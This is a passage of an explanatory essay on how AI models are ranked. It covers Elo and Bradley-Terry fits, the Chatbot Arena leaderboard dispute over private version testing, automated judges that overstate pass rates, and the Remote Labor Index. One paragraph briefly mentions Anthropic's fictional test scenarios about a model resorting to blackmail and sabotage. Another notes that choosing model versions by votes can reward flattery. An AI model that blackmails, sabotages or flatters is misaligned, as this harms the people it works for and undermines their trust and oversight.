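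The fragility of batch fits affects some of the early scores. If every pair in Anthropic's 2021 test had about 430 comparisons, deleting about 35 of the 6,000 choices would put the 13B model ahead of the 52B one. Those 35 could come from about ten conversations. Reversing the order of the 3B and 13B models would take more than 300 deletions. The order of the two largest models was therefore fragile, as their small gap suggested, while the large gaps were not.

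### From paid labelers to public votes

In July 2023, Anthropic still reported Elo scores from its own human comparisons in the Claude 2 model card (also called a system card), a published document about the model's abilities and risks. The public announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), gave exam results instead, such as 76.5% on the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam.

A year later, Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* gave win rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the older Claude 3 Opus on separate kinds of task. Experts preferred the newer model as often as 82% of the time in law and 73% in finance and philosophy, which correspond to leads of about 263 and 173 Elo points. Reporting the subjects separately avoids averaging law and poetry into one number, and legal experts are better able to notice legal mistakes.

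By then the best-known Elo-style scores came from Chatbot Arena, a site outside the laboratories that opened in 2023. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site first used Elo ratings updated after each vote, then replaced them with a Bradley-Terry fit. Laboratories came to compete for first place. In November 2024 a Google model took it on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st.

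Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that such quick changes are a sign of companies testing many versions at once. They analysed about 2 million comparisons and found that some companies could test models privately on the site and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The highest of 27 scores will usually be too high, because it reflects luck as well as quality. (Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

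To show the effect, they entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. They also simulated testing many versions and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the two copies' margins of error, roughly 20 points each way, overlap, so the difference could easily be chance. It also objected that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose arbitrary spread determined the result. In LMArena's own simulation, the best of 50 entries with 3,000 votes each gained only about 11 points, and the gain shrank as new votes came in.

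A rough calculation supports the operators on this point. With 3,000 votes and win rates near 50%, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. If 50 entries are equally good, the highest score among them will on average be 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points.

A company that tests 27 versions gains partly from luck, but also because some versions really are more popular than others. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, presents the operators' argument that helping a company find its best version is part of a benchmark's job. This is true if "best" means most popular with the site's voters. Choosing a version by votes is much like rejection sampling with whole models in place of single answers, and it can favour length, confidence or flattery in the same way. The blogger Simon Willison complained that the operators' first response ignored the hidden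 scores, which would have helped outsiders judge how well a company was doing.

LMArena denied favouring large companies and said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena agreed to mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

The two sides also disagreed about how much of the data open models get. The operators say the paper puts the share at 8.8%, while their own figure is 40.9%. The difference comes mostly from how each side defines "open". Singh and colleagues report that fully open-source models get 8.9% and models whose parameters anyone can download get another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

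Access to Arena data can be valuable. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's operators replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge. ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena scores, according to the paper, but this might not hold for a model trained on Arena requests.

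A final criticism is that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models. If two models were never paired, a Bradley-Terry fit can compare them only through a chain of shared opponents, and removing models leaves fewer of these chains. The early studies avoided this problem by comparing a handful of models over a short period.

### Language models as judges

Replacing human judges with a language model makes comparisons much cheaper, but the problems of ranking remain. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines cycles in model judges' choices, using groups of three models chosen for large or small differences in quality. Huang and colleagues found that deleting votes affected rankings based on model judges about as much as rankings based on human judges.

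A model judge can also rank AI systems correctly while giving them badly inaccurate scores. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge built to decide whether a client would accept an AI's freelance work. The researchers adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate on four older models matched the human evaluators', then used it on two newer models.

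| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human one, so the judge could have produced a respectable leaderboard while overstating the new models' success by a factor of two to three. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. To see this, the judge had to open the 3D file in the right program, which it couldn't do reliably. OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with GDPval, its test of professional work, where an automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other.

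### Separate tests for alignment

In 2022, Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness were Anthropic's main evidence that its training had worked. By 2026, it treated alignment as a separate subject. Its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has one section on performance and another on safety and alignment. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the previous version's system card, reports that the card is more than 200 pages long and that such cards cover safety, alignment and model welfare.

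Tests of specific behaviours, such as Anthropic's fictional scenarios about blackmail and sabotage, measure how often a model misbehaves. An Elo score could improve by the same amount whether the better model misbehaved in 3% or 30% of cases. But researchers have to think of a behaviour before they can test for it, while a labeler comparing two answers may notice something nobody expected. In 2025, expert testers noticed a problem with GPT-4o that none of OpenAI's tests measured, which is a reason to use both methods.

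### Comparison with paid professionals

Researchers have continued to compare AI with human workers, on much harder tasks than in Anthropic's 2022 test against hired writers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. On average, a project had taken the professional 28.9 hours and cost about $630. An AI agent, a model that can use software and work through many steps by itself, received the same instructions and files.

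Three evaluators compared each result with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, or six projects. Common failures included corrupted files, missing parts and videos that were too short, such as one that ran eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

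The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but nearly every project failed, and two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and making evaluations longer than the current average of 11.4 minutes.

The index also has Elo scores, because progress is hard to see when automation rates are near zero. Evaluators chose which of two agents came closer to finishing a project, even if both had failed. The scale puts the professionals at 1,000 points, and Manus scored 509. By the Elo formula, Manus should match or beat a professional 5.6% of the time, more than double the actual 2.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 411 points, the formula gives 3.3%, but the actual figure was 0.8%. The Elo scores are useful for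 comparing agents, but they are evidently a poor guide to how often an agent's work is good enough for a client, which only the automation rate measures.

That rate rose quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety. Some of the increase came from giving agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it improved.

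Anthropic's 2022 assistant had a win rate of about 57% against people, but only for single replies to mostly easy questions. Fable 5's lower rate of 15.8% is a far greater achievement, even with ties counted as successes, because it is for complete pieces of paid work.

The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or managing a team, so the result doesn't mean that Fable 5 could do 16% of all freelance jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect models that improve on such tests to become more useful in practice, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, later tested six models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six, including Fable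 5.2, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.
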